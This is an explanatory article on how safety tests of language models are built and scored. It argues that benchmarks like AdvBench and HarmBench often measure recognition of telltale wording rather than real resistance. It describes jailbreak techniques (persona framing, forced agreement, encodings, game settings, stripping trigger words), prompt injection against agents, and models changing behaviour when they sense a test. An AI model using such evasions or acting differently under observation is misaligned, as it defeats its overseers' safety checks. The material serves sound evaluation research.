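# Fingerprints in adversarial test items: when a safety evaluation measures detection of attacks instead of resistance to them

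## How attack tests for language models are built and scored

An attack test checks how safely a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, behaves. The tester gives the model inputs that ask for something harmful or try to trick it into acting against the person it works for, and counts how often they succeed. According to *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), refusal rates from these tests feed directly into safety policy documents and into model cards, in which developers describe a new model.

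The inputs in an attack test stand in for what ordinary users and real attackers will send once the model is in use, and they may represent it badly. If the test inputs share phrasing or a layout that is rare elsewhere, a model can score well by reacting to that pattern alone. How much this matters depends on how models learn to refuse requests, and on how testers write their inputs and count the results.

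### Refusal and the ways around it

A language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text across a large part of the internet. This stage doesn't teach it to refuse requests, so developers train it further. A taxonomy of attacks on AI systems from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes two usual steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a small set of high-quality answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns their preferences, and its ratings become the reward for training the original model.

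Safety training aims to prevent harmful output, and its most visible product is refusal. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes refusal as a mechanism by which a model identifies a request as harmful and then declines it. This description does not specify exactly what the model has learned to identify.

In this literature, a harmful request is one that most people would not want a public model to fulfil, such as a request for help with fraud or a weapon. A jailbreak reworks such a request so that a model that would refuse the plain version answers it. NIST sorts handmade jailbreaks into two families. The first pits the model's tendency to follow instructions against its safety training. For example, the user tells the model to open with an enthusiastic "yes", forbids it to apologise, or gives it the role of an unscrupulous character. The second puts the request into a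 form that the model can interpret but that its safety training probably never covered, such as Morse code or a less common language.

Prompt injection exploits a different weakness, which is that a language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text. NIST likens this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a form field. In a direct injection, the user types text that overrides the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the instruction in something the model will read later, such as a web page or an email, and the user is often the victim. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes this with a context that has three parts: a system prompt *s*, a user message *u* and data *d*. The model should follow *s* and *u* but not any instructions in *d*. The attacker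 places a text *x* inside *d* and succeeds if the model obeys it.

Indirect injection matters most for agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools. The model chooses an action, such as searching the inbox, sending a message, or paying a bill. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the model's context, and the model then chooses the next action. Any tool result can contain a stranger's text, and a successful injection may lead to a bank transfer, which is more serious than the bad advice a successful jailbreak produces.

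### From item to attack success rate

An attack item is a test input that contains a harmful request, a planted instruction or an opportunity to misbehave. In the usual jailbreak test, as Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, researchers choose a set of forbidden prompts, a jailbreak algorithm rewrites them, the model under test responds, and an evaluation method scores the responses. Researchers can also submit the prompts unchanged. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat this as a special case of the rewriting step and note that many jailbreak studies report a "baseline" rate obtained this way.

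The judge is whatever scores the responses. It can be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases, or another language model with grading instructions. In agent tests, it is often a short program that checks whether the agent sent the email or moved the money.

The attack success rate is the share of attack items on which the model does what the attacker wants. Mazeika and colleagues write it, for a harmful behaviour *y* and *N* test inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ aimed at it, as

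ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *c*(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*)

where *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's response to the *i*-th input and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. To get a rate for a whole test set, one averages over all its behaviours.

Suppose a test has ten items and the model refuses seven. It answers the eighth in full. It answers the ninth in part, and on the tenth it agrees with enthusiasm and then writes nothing of use. A judge that only looks for refusals counts three successes, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. A judge that asks whether the response helps the attacker counts two, and the rate is 20%. The grader of Souly and colleagues is finer. It gives each response the score

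(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. If the full answer earns 1 and 1, the partial one 0.5 and 0.75, and the empty one 0 and 0, the scores are 1, 0.625 and 0, and the average over ten items is about 0.16. The model's behaviour is the same in all three cases.

The choice of judge greatly affects an attack's measured success. Souly and colleagues compared automated judges with human labellers on 1,361 responses. A search for refusal phrases overrated success by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own grader was off by about 0.01.

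The number of tries matters about as much. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study that gave one jailbreak 392 attempts per prompt and counted any success, while the rival method got one attempt. A prompt that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 tries with probability 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. They also took 160 unaltered prompts and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat, a small open model from Meta, at a setting that makes its output very random. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. An earlier study, with a somewhat different judge, had reported 31% from a single try. Readers can therefore learn little from a success rate unless it is reported with the judge and the number of tries.

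### What the rate leaves out

A model that refused every input would have an attack success rate of zero, the best possible score, but it would be useless. Four other terms describe what researchers look at besides this rate.

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless input, often because it resembles an attack. A common measure is XSTest, a test set with 250 safe prompts. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) explains that these prompts have sensitive surface features and that any refusal of them is a mistake.

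Chain of thought is the text a model writes to work through a problem before answering. Testers read it for hints about why the model refused or complied, but the written reasoning may not match the process that produced the answer.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. They can use it to estimate, for instance, whether the model represents a request as harmful, even when the written answer doesn't show this.

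Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that its input is part of a test. It is verbalised if the model says so in its reasoning or answer, and unverbalised if the model recognises the test but mentions it in neither.

### Four test sets from 2023 and 2024

Much of the published evidence comes from a few public test sets. They are old by the standards of the field, and the models first tested on them are long out of date, but researchers still use the items.

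Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the first of these tests, AdvBench, to supply targets for the attack algorithm they introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. The algorithm searches for a suffix, a string of often meaningless text that makes a model begin its reply with agreement when added to a harmful request. At each step it uses the model's gradients to find promising replacements for single tokens (the word fragments in which models read text), tests a batch of them and keeps the best. The researchers wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then showed them five at a time to a model without safety training and had it produce ten more per round until they had about 500. A typical item is a single imperative sentence, without context, requesting instructions, a plan or a piece of writing related to a named crime or other harm.

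Zou and colleagues assumed that models would refuse these sentences as written. They wrote that most models with safety training "will not produce them if queried directly", and they used the benchmark to measure how well their attack overcame those refusals. Their baseline results fit the assumption. On 388 items without a suffix, the success rate was 1.8% for GPT-3.5, 8.0% for GPT-4 and zero for two Claude models and Google's PaLM-2. When they tried several suffixes on each item and counted any success, the rate rose to 86.6% for GPT-3.5 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only to 2.1% for Claude 2.

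A group at the University of Illinois, the Center for AI Safety and other institutions then released HarmBench in February 2024. Mazeika and colleagues wanted to make attack methods comparable, since earlier papers had used at least nine different set-ups. They summarised the usage policies of four developers and used the summary to write 510 harmful behaviours by hand. Of these, 200 are plain one-line requests modelled on AdvBench and similar sets, 100 ask for copyrighted text, 100 come with a passage of context and 110 come with an image. The group tried to filter out requests that many people might make for good reasons. In each test, an attack method turns a behaviour into test inputs, the model responds, and a classifier decides whether the response shows the behaviour or a clear attempt at it. Incorrect code for a malicious program still counts as a successful attack, because the test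 is meant to measure the model's willingness separately from its skill. The first study ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. One method, "Direct Request", uses no attack technique and serves as a baseline.

Souly and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, released StrongREJECT, also in February 2024. They argued that many reported jailbreaks produced useless answers. StrongREJECT pairs the grader described above with 313 forbidden prompts in six categories, about 70% of them new. The prompts are specific questions with checkable answers. The group kept only prompts that the latest models from the major developers refused, so a low success rate on the unaltered prompts partly reflects this selection.

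*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), from ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, tests indirect prompt injection in four simulated workplaces with tools such as email, calendars and a bank account. Each item pairs an ordinary user task, such as counting the day's appointments, with an attacker's goal, such as forwarding a security code. The attacker's text sits in a message or file that the agent will read while doing the user's task. Every user task in a workplace is paired with every attacker goal there, which gives 40 × 6 items for office work, 21 × 5 for the chat program Slack, 20 × 7 for travel and 16 × 9 for banking, or 629 in all. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a later count of more than 900. A program checks the final state of the workplace to determine whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's did.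 Using a language model as the judge would be risky because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo to be extended. They supplied a few general-purpose injection texts and expected others to add adaptive attacks, which are revised in response to a particular model or defence. According to Damianakis and Psounis, most published success rates for prompt injection still come from small fixed sets of handwritten texts.

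### Bare items as a safety test

AdvBench and HarmBench are lists of behaviours an attacker wants from a model, and an attack algorithm is supposed to supply the attack. Many papers leave out the algorithm and measure safety by how often models refuse the bare items. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) bases its main safety evaluation on requests from AdvBench and a similar list, MaliciousInstruct, put directly to the models, and uses jailbreak benchmarks as an extension. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026) reports the refusal rate on 400 HarmBench prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) takes all but 30 of its 875 "bare requests" from AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT.

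There is a case for testing models with bare requests, because some people with bad intentions do ask plainly, and a model that helps them has an obvious problem. Bare requests can still be used to distinguish weak models from strong ones. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026), Llama 2 7B Chat gave safe responses to 99.8% of unaltered AdvBench items and DeepSeek-7B-Chat to only 54.8%.

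For most recent models, though, the rates are low. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) ran the bare items on ten models for each set, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o. The mean attack success rate was 3.86% on AdvBench, 10.55% on HarmBench and 3.54% on StrongREJECT. They count more than 5,700 papers that cite AdvBench, HarmBench or the main test sets derived from them, so many judgements about which models are safe rely on rates like these.

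A model could get a low attack success rate by responding to what the test items ask for or to how they look, since a one-line demand that explicitly states the crime is unusual. Both explanations predict the same test score, but very different behaviour towards an attacker who words the request differently. If the items are easy to recognise, a low attack success rate alone doesn't show which explanation is correct.

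## Detection and resistance: what a safety score can and cannot show

A fingerprint is a feature that is common in attack items but rare in the deployment inputs they represent, which makes the items recognizable. Deployment inputs are whatever a model receives in real use, from ordinary users or real attackers. Test items alone are not enough to identify a fingerprint, because the definition depends on how common the feature is in both groups. The phrase "without getting caught" is a fingerprint if test writers use it often and criminals seldom do, but not if criminals use it just as often.

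The feature can be a harmless phrase. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026), researchers took a version of Llama 3 with no safeguards and trained it to refuse harmful queries. The model also began to refuse harmless parts of those queries, such as mentions of innocent events and requests for help. It refused them less often as the researchers rephrased them to look less like the training queries. Grammar can matter too. A typical AdvBench item is an imperative, but in *Mood Matters* (2026), harmful requests succeeded more often in the conditional than in any other grammatical form the researchers tried.

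Detection means refusing, or otherwise behaving well, because of a fingerprint. Resistance means doing so because of what the input asks for, whether or not a fingerprint is present. To tell them apart, an evaluator would remove the fingerprint from an item, leave the request unchanged and submit it again. If the model now complies, it first refused because it detected the fingerprint.

Detection and resistance both describe the cause of a model's behaviour, which can differ from what the model represents internally. In *Mood Matters*, the internal representation of harmful intent stayed stable across grammatical forms, but refusals did not. A model can apparently represent a request as harmful and still refuse it only when it is phrased in a familiar form.

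### One score, two unknowns

Let *d* be the share of attack items that a model refuses because it recognises a fingerprint, and *r* the share of the remaining items that it resists. Its safety score *S* is the share of all attack items on which it behaves well, or one minus the attack success rate:

*S* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*r*

Suppose a model recognises 95% of the items in a test and resists all of those, plus 20% of the rest. Its score is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.96. Suppose also that real attackers word their requests differently, and only 10% of their inputs carry a cue that the model recognises. Its score in deployment is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.28. The attack success rate against the same model rises from 4% in the test to 72% in deployment.

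The test score doesn't reveal this because it is one number that depends on two unknowns. For any *d* up to 0.96 there is an *r* that gives the same result:

| Recognised in the test (*d*) | Resisted among the rest (*r*) | Test score | Score in deployment, if *d* falls to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.28 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| 0 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

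Adding more items of the same kind doesn't help. It only gives a more precise estimate of 0.96.

If *d*′ is the share of attacks that the model recognises in deployment, the score drops by (*d* − *d*′)(1 − *r*), which is 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 in the example. The drop is small if the fingerprints are nearly as common in deployment as in the test, or if *r* is close to 1. A high *d* is therefore harmless in itself, since a model might recognise 95% of the items by their wording and still be able to resist all of them without that cue. But a high *d* leaves few items on which to measure *r*.

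A tester can separate detection (*d*) from resistance (*r*) by removing every fingerprint from the items, changing nothing else, and measuring again. Then *d* is zero and the new score is *r*. Golchin and Wetter attempted something like this with AdvBench, and the mean attack success rate rose from under 4% to 87.54%. How much of that rise is due to the wording depends on what else their rewriting changed.

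The formula treats recognition as all or nothing, although in practice a cue may only make refusal more likely. It also assumes that *r* is the same in the test and in deployment, although real attackers may be more skilled than the people who wrote the test. The argument still holds without these simplifications, because a more realistic formula would have more unknowns and still only one score.

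### The same problem in older test sets

Researchers found this problem in language inference, a task in which a program reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For a large data set called SNLI, crowd workers read a sentence and wrote a new one for each of the three answers. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the sentences the workers wrote. Doing the task properly requires both sentences, but the classifier was right 67.0% of the time, against 34.3% for always guessing the most common answer.

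The crowd workers tended to use words like "nobody" and "no" when writing contradictions, and often removed a detail when writing a sentence that followed from the one they were given. Gururangan and colleagues called the resulting patterns annotation artefacts. They then split the test set into easy items, which a classifier that saw only half of each item got right, and hard items, which it got wrong. The best of three leading models scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones.

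Language models also leave such patterns. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) repeated the experiment on inference data written by language models, and classifiers that saw only the second sentence again did well. Classifiers trained on one language model's sentences also did much better on other language models' sentences than on human-written ones, so the models probably produce some of the same patterns. This matters for attack items because a language model wrote most of AdvBench.

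Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, grouped many cases of this kind under the name "shortcut learning". A shortcut is a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are in the other two corners. The network learns to classify by position and ignores shape. Tests with pictures from the same source can't reveal this, because position and shape give the same answers there. If the stars are moved to the moons' corners, the network misclassifies them as moons.

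Their example from animal research is rats that seemed to tell apart subtle colours on the walls of a maze, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats were smelling the paint, and when the researchers controlled for smell, the ability disappeared.

Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting items with telltale cues to repair a test can create new artefacts. Deleting every contradiction that contains "no", for example, makes the word a sign of the other two answers. They suggest spreading each cue evenly across the answers instead. For a safety test, that means putting the fingerprint into harmless inputs as well as attacks.

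### Four cells

This gives four groups of inputs: attacks and harmless requests, each with and without the fingerprint. The refusal rates below are invented.

| | With fingerprint | Without fingerprint | Effect of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 96% | 28% | 68 points |
| Harmless | 60% | 2% | 58 points |
| Effect of intent | 36 points | 26 points | |

The attack row repeats the two scores from the worked example. The second is 28% rather than 20% because rewriting is seldom perfect, and here one rewritten attack in ten still carries a cue that the model recognises.

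Across each row, the intent stays the same and the wording changes, which changes the refusal rate by an average of 63 points. Changing the intent within a column changes it by an average of 31 points, so intent affects this model's refusals about half as much as wording does. A pure keyword filter would refuse the same share of both groups with the fingerprint, and a model that judged by intent alone would show no difference between the columns.

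Suppose a tester ran only a standard attack benchmark and a sample of ordinary chats. The results would be 96% and 2%. Those two groups differ in both intent and wording, so the results can't separate the two effects, even though they look like almost perfect discrimination between harmful and harmless. A second model with rates of 96%, 90%, 8% and 2% would get identical results, and for that model wording changes the rate by 6 points and intent by 88.

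Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, ran a version of this design on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, with 120 prompts per cell. Kwon divided harmful prompts from AdvBench by whether they contained trigger words from a list fixed in advance. The harmless prompts were the safe ones from XSTest, which sound alarming, and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca data set. The model refused 100% of the harmful prompts with trigger words, 100% of those without, 59% of the alarming harmless prompts and 8% of the ordinary ones. Because the model refused every harmful prompt even without trigger words, adding them could not raise the rate, so Kwon repeated the test on SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less. That model refused 66% of the harmful prompts with trigger words and 59% of those without.

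These figures suggest that intent matters far more than wording. They are evidence, at least in two small models, that refusal is not just a reaction to a list of bad words. They are weaker evidence about fingerprints in general, because both harmful cells consist of AdvBench items. Kwon chose them to keep the source and phrasing constant, but as a result both cells contain every feature that AdvBench items share, apart from the listed words. The two harmless cells come from different data sets, so Kwon treats the 51-point difference between them as an upper limit on the effect of wording.

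Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, took 130 harmful prompts that all eight of their models had answered and, without changing the request, added a single unrelated word from a list of 99 harm-related words. Refusals rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points. In one model, Qwen3.5-4B, refusals rose even on prompts for which it could reliably name the misplaced word in a fresh chat, so confusion about the request does not fully explain the increase.

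They found the same effect in harmless prompts that the models had wrongly refused. Replacing one influential word with a harmless-sounding synonym lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points, while replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points. To check whether adding any word would have the same effect, they also added each word from 24 pairs of a harmful and a neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden", to each of 96 prompts and compared the model's internal state after each. Different harmful words shifted that state in much the same direction, and artificially shifting it further in that direction produced more refusals.

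Some words lower a model's refusal rate instead of raising it. When Zhang and colleagues added style words such as "poetic" or "whimsical" to harmful prompts, Qwen3.5-4B's refusal rate was 19 points lower than with neutral words of the same length. Test items full of such words would make a model look less safe than it is in deployment.

This shows that wording itself has a causal effect. The size of the effect in a given test depends on how much the wording of its items differs from that of real inputs. A single added word is a small difference compared with an entire benchmark style.

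### Attack, test and purpose

A model may recognise an attack item as an attack, as part of a test, or as a test of something in particular, such as its willingness to help with weapons. These kinds of recognition can occur separately, and they have different consequences for the score.

Recognising an attack can be correct in deployment too, because real attacks exist. The score misleads only to the extent that real attacks look different from those in the test. But a cue that truly marks tests doesn't appear in real inputs, so good behaviour that depends on it won't be triggered after release.

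An item can be an obvious attack without looking like a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign "§" in its answer whenever it took a prompt for an evaluation. The sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, but in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It appeared in 14.8% of answers to WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with a chatbot.

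The 5.0% is probably too low. The sign mostly tracked exam-like formats, and before this training the model had mentioned an intent to evaluate it on 14.0% of HarmBench items. Even so, a collection of openly harmful requests triggered the sign less often than real conversations did. Methods that read a model's internal state face a similar difficulty. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* also used a four-part design and found that probes for "this is a test" responded overwhelmingly to the structured layout of benchmarks.

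A model's belief about what a test measures, right or wrong, is sometimes called objective awareness. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, found that Claude Sonnet 3.7 almost always recognized one of its scenarios as a test of alignment, meaning whether the model pursues the goals it is supposed to. In another study, compliance varied with the content of the belief. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* sorted the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B by whether the model thought the user was testing its ability to follow instructions or its boundaries. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it thought the test was about ability.

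Recognising an attack should make a model refuse more, but recognising a test can make it refuse more or less. According to *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, models that notice a test may try to pass it, but may also comply more readily with harmful prompts because no real consequences seem to follow. The decomposition above covers only recognition that leads to good behaviour. Where recognising a test leads to compliance, the test makes the model look worse than it is.

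### Three borderline cases

Golchin and Wetter write that even minimally capable attackers rarely use language as open as the benchmarks do. This is their judgement, and they do not test it on real attacks. Some attackers surely write crudely. Donnelly and colleagues point out that WildChat contains many jailbreak-style questions from real users, which may resemble test items.

Suppose that 40% of real attackers write attacks just like the benchmark's and the rest leave no recognisable cue. The model from the worked example would recognise 0.40 × 0.95 = 38% of real attacks, and its score in deployment would be 0.38 + 0.62 × 0.20, or about 0.50. That is much better than 0.28 and much worse than 0.96. The benchmark is a fair test of how the model handles crude attackers, but its score is misleading when read as a result for all attackers. Finding the right mixture requires data about real attacks,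 which studying the benchmark cannot provide.

A spam filter that blocks any email containing certain words doesn't resist spam in the sense defined above, because it ignores what the email is for. It isn't detecting fingerprints either, as long as those words are as common in the spam people receive as in the emails used to test it. Its test score then accurately predicts how well it will work next week. The formula would count its successes towards *r*, which gives the right prediction of the score but misdescribes how the filter works. If spammers change their vocabulary and the tester keeps using the old emails, the same words become fingerprints, even though the filter and the test haven't changed.

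A filter that looks for certain words also blocks innocent emails that contain them, and defences for language models can make the same mistake. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) reports that models trained to withstand prompt injection rejected more harmless inputs when researchers added keywords associated with attacks. A test made up only of attacks can't reveal this problem, because it includes no harmless inputs with the fingerprint.

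The last case is an employee whose company sends fake phishing emails as training. The fakes all come from one supplier and share a layout, and she reports 19 out of 20. Then a criminal sends her a fake invoice, copied from a genuine one that a firm she deals with uses, and she pays it. Her 95% score measured almost only detection, because she could recognize the training emails by their layout.

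It also matters what she recognised, although the company would see the same 95% in each of the following cases. If she had learned that phishing emails look like the fakes, she made an honest mistake about phishing, and more varied training would help. If she had learned to spot the supplier's emails as drills, more varied fakes from the same supplier might only make her better at spotting them. And if she knew that the company counted reports but not clicks, she might have reported every fake and still opened the attachments.

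### Is detection a defence in its own right?

Someone who runs a public chatbot may not care why it refuses an attack. Pattern matching takes little compute and stops a lot of crude abuse, and virus scanners have long relied on it. On this view, it is unfair to discount detection when judging a model's safety, because the attack fails whatever caused the refusal.

This is right for attackers who keep using the cue, but it fails for those who can drop it. Research on image recognition shows how completely it can fail. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person hardly notices, but in a way that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. When attempts to classify such images correctly kept failing, researchers tried to detect and reject them instead.

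Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors against three kinds of attacker. The first doesn't know there is a detector, the second knows everything about it, and the third knows how it was built but has no access to the finished detector, so trains a copy to practise on.

One detector, a network retrained to sort altered images of handwritten digits into a class of their own, caught 98.5% of the images from an attacker who didn't know about it. When the attacker knew everything, every attack succeeded, and the images had to be altered only about 10% more than without the detector. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detectors in this way. They concluded that properties thought to be intrinsic to adversarial examples were not, and that the detectors had learned the characteristics of particular attack methods.

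A fixed list of attack items corresponds to the attacker who doesn't know about the detector. The items in AdvBench, for example, could not have been adapted to models that came out years later. A score of 96% on such a list is comparable to the 98.5%, and it doesn't show how the model would respond to an attacker who adapts.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves the claim in its title by showing how to turn a detector into a classifier. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels an original image, and either rejects or correctly labels every version of it within some distance ε. A classifier built from this detector can correctly label every version within ε/2. If the detector accepts an altered image, the classifier uses the detector's label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches everything within ε/2 of the altered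 image for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. The search always finds one because the original is in range. Any image it finds is within ε/2 + ε/2 = ε of the original, so its label is correct.

The search would take far too long to be practical, but the proof can be used to check claims about detectors. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. One detector's claimed accuracy of 75% implied a classifier with 75% accuracy at a level of alteration where the best known classifier reached only 30%. According to Tramèr, the main reason was that most of the researchers had tested their detectors only on fixed attacks and assumed the results held for all attacks.

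The proof doesn't carry over directly to language models because it depends on a measure of distance between inputs, and there is no obvious one for requests that an attacker can rewrite from scratch. Tramèr leaves open whether a similar result holds for less structured changes. But rewriting a request from scratch gives an attacker more freedom than making small changes to an image, so there is little reason to expect detection to be easier for text.

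Detectors can also reject normal inputs, and a test made up only of attack items can't measure how often they do. On a set of small colour photographs, the detectors that had done so well on digits had to reject 40% of normal images to catch 70% of altered ones. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) lists reporting both rates among Carlini and Wagner's recommendations.

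How much protection a cue gives therefore depends on how much the attacker loses by dropping it. An attacker loses nothing by leaving out the word "illegal", but leaving out the name of the poison they want to make would probably get them a useless answer, so real attackers will tend to keep the name or convey it some other way. A model that reacts to the poison however it is described is already close to reacting to what the attacker is requesting.

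## Openly harmful wording in sets of harmful requests

Golchin and Wetter argue that the standard test sets are full of "triggering cues", words or phrases that sound openly harmful, and that these cues are the main reason models refuse the items. Some cues name what the attacker wants, while others could be left out without the attacker losing anything. In their February 2026 study, they first examine the text of AdvBench and HarmBench and then test ten models on items rewritten without the cues.

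### Words and phrases that recur

Golchin and Wetter pooled AdvBench with the 200 plain requests in HarmBench. They removed function words, along with verbs such as "write" and "create" that only tell the model what to do, and drew word clouds of the 40 most frequent single words, word pairs and three-word phrases. "Steal" and "hack" are prominent, and the longer phrases include "commit identity theft" and "without getting caught".

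They sort cues into two types. An inherent cue, such as "steal", sounds bad wherever it appears. A contextual cue is harmless in most settings but signals bad intent next to a harmful request. Examples are "step-by-step instructions" and "without getting caught", whose individual words are neutral. An attacker can drop most contextual cues without losing anything, but some inherent cues name the harm itself.

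These cues are fingerprints only if they are rare in real attacks, which a word cloud can't show. Golchin and Wetter also picked out the cues by eye, and people may be poor judges of which words affect a model. Zhang and colleagues added each of 71,583 words to the end of prompts and measured how far it moved the internal state of Qwen3.5-4B towards refusal. On ordinary harmless prompts, none of the 99 harm-related words they had listed in advance was among the ten with the largest effect. "Bomb" ranked at the 97th percentile on one set of prompts but only at the 70th on another. The ranking also varied between the eight models, although 60 words were in the top 1% for all of them.

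### Near-duplicates

Many items in AdvBench are nearly identical. Golchin and Wetter measured this with a sentence-embedding model, which turns sentences into vectors so that similar sentences lie close together. They computed the cosine similarity of every pair of items (identical sentences score 1) and counted an item as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other item reached a chosen threshold.

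Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 items were duplicates at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11% were duplicates at 0.99. Only about 11% were unique at 0.85, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had fewer duplicates than AdvBench. At 0.85, 16% of its items were duplicates, compared with 3.5% of its own matched sample from GSM8K.

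Part of this gap may come from item length. A typical GSM8K problem describes a situation over several sentences, while an AdvBench item is one sentence and has less room to differ from the others. Short harmless instructions would have been a closer comparison. It probably also matters that a language model wrote most of AdvBench.

Duplication makes a test less informative, because 50 versions of one request count as 50 results. It makes a model look safer only if the model handles the repeated requests better than the others. Golchin and Wetter also treat duplication as a sign that the items resemble everyday prompts and so are not "out-of-distribution", but a set of identical items could still be unlike anything an ordinary user sends.

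Duplicates don't explain the low attack success rates either. Before testing any model, Golchin and Wetter kept only one item from each group of items with a similarity above 0.9, which cut AdvBench to 207 items. The mean success rate on the original wording was still below 4%.

### Ten models before and after the rewriting

GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, rewrote each item to imply its harmful aim instead of stating it, then judged the answers. A rewritten item counted as a successful attack only if GPT-5.1 rated the answer both unsafe and practical, meaning usable in the real world. Golchin and Wetter had designed the procedure around AdvBench and HarmBench, so they added StrongREJECT to see whether the result held on another dataset. They left out the 25 StrongREJECT items that come from AdvBench.

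| Test set | Items | Mean attack success, original wording | Mean attack success, rewritten | Lowest and highest model, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% | 79.71% and 95.65% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% | 70.50% and 89.00% |
| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% | 73.96% and 96.53% |

The rate rose steeply for every model on every set. The smallest increase was 44 points, for Grok 4 on HarmBench, partly because it already complied with 36% of the original items. On AdvBench, the rate went from 1.93% to 82.61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from zero to 81.18% for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with none of the original AdvBench items but 95.65% of the rewritten ones, the highest rate of the ten. The original scores were therefore unreliable even for ranking the models by safety.

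The rewriting changed more than the triggering cues. If it had removed every fingerprint and changed nothing else, the formula *S* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*r* would put resistance (*r*) on AdvBench at about 0.12 and detection (*d*) at about 0.96. Golchin and Wetter draw roughly this conclusion when they write that refusals are "largely driven by the presence of triggering cues".

### Invented settings

The rewriting replaced loaded words with neutral ones and moved requests from the real world to an invented setting, such as a game. Golchin and Wetter include the second step because real people and institutions can be cues in a harmful request. But using an invented setting is also a known jailbreak technique. *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which games and simulated scenarios made models more likely to violate their constraints.

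Framing alone can greatly change how often models refuse. *DeflectBench* (2026) tested whether models would write fallacious arguments about 80 claims under seven framings. Refusal rates for the individual claims ranged only from 19.3% to 30.3%. But when asked for a personal attack on a named fictional opponent, models nearly always refused under a direct framing and almost never refused under a "coach" framing. The framings also differed in the role they gave the model and in the output format, so the result can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

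To separate the effect of wording from that of setting, a tester would need four versions of each item: the original, one with only the wording changed, one with only the setting changed, and one with both changed. The published results cover only the original and the version with both changed. The 84-point rise on AdvBench is therefore the combined effect, and the study doesn't show how much each change contributed.

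Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about the effect of wording alone. In harmful prompts that a model had refused, they replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym that had no harmful association, and left the setting unchanged. Refusals fell by 8 to 23 points across eight models. In 23 prompts, the most influential element was a phrase like "without getting caught", and deleting it lowered refusals by 17 to 36 points. Harmfulness scores from an automated judge rose by at most 0.04, so many of the new answers were presumably of little use to an attacker.

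These effects are real but much smaller than 84 points. They may understate the combined effect of cues. If an item contains three cues and any one of them is enough to cause a refusal, the model will keep refusing until all three are removed. The eight models are also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The differences were even smaller in Kwon's comparison within AdvBench, but it varied only the listed trigger words.

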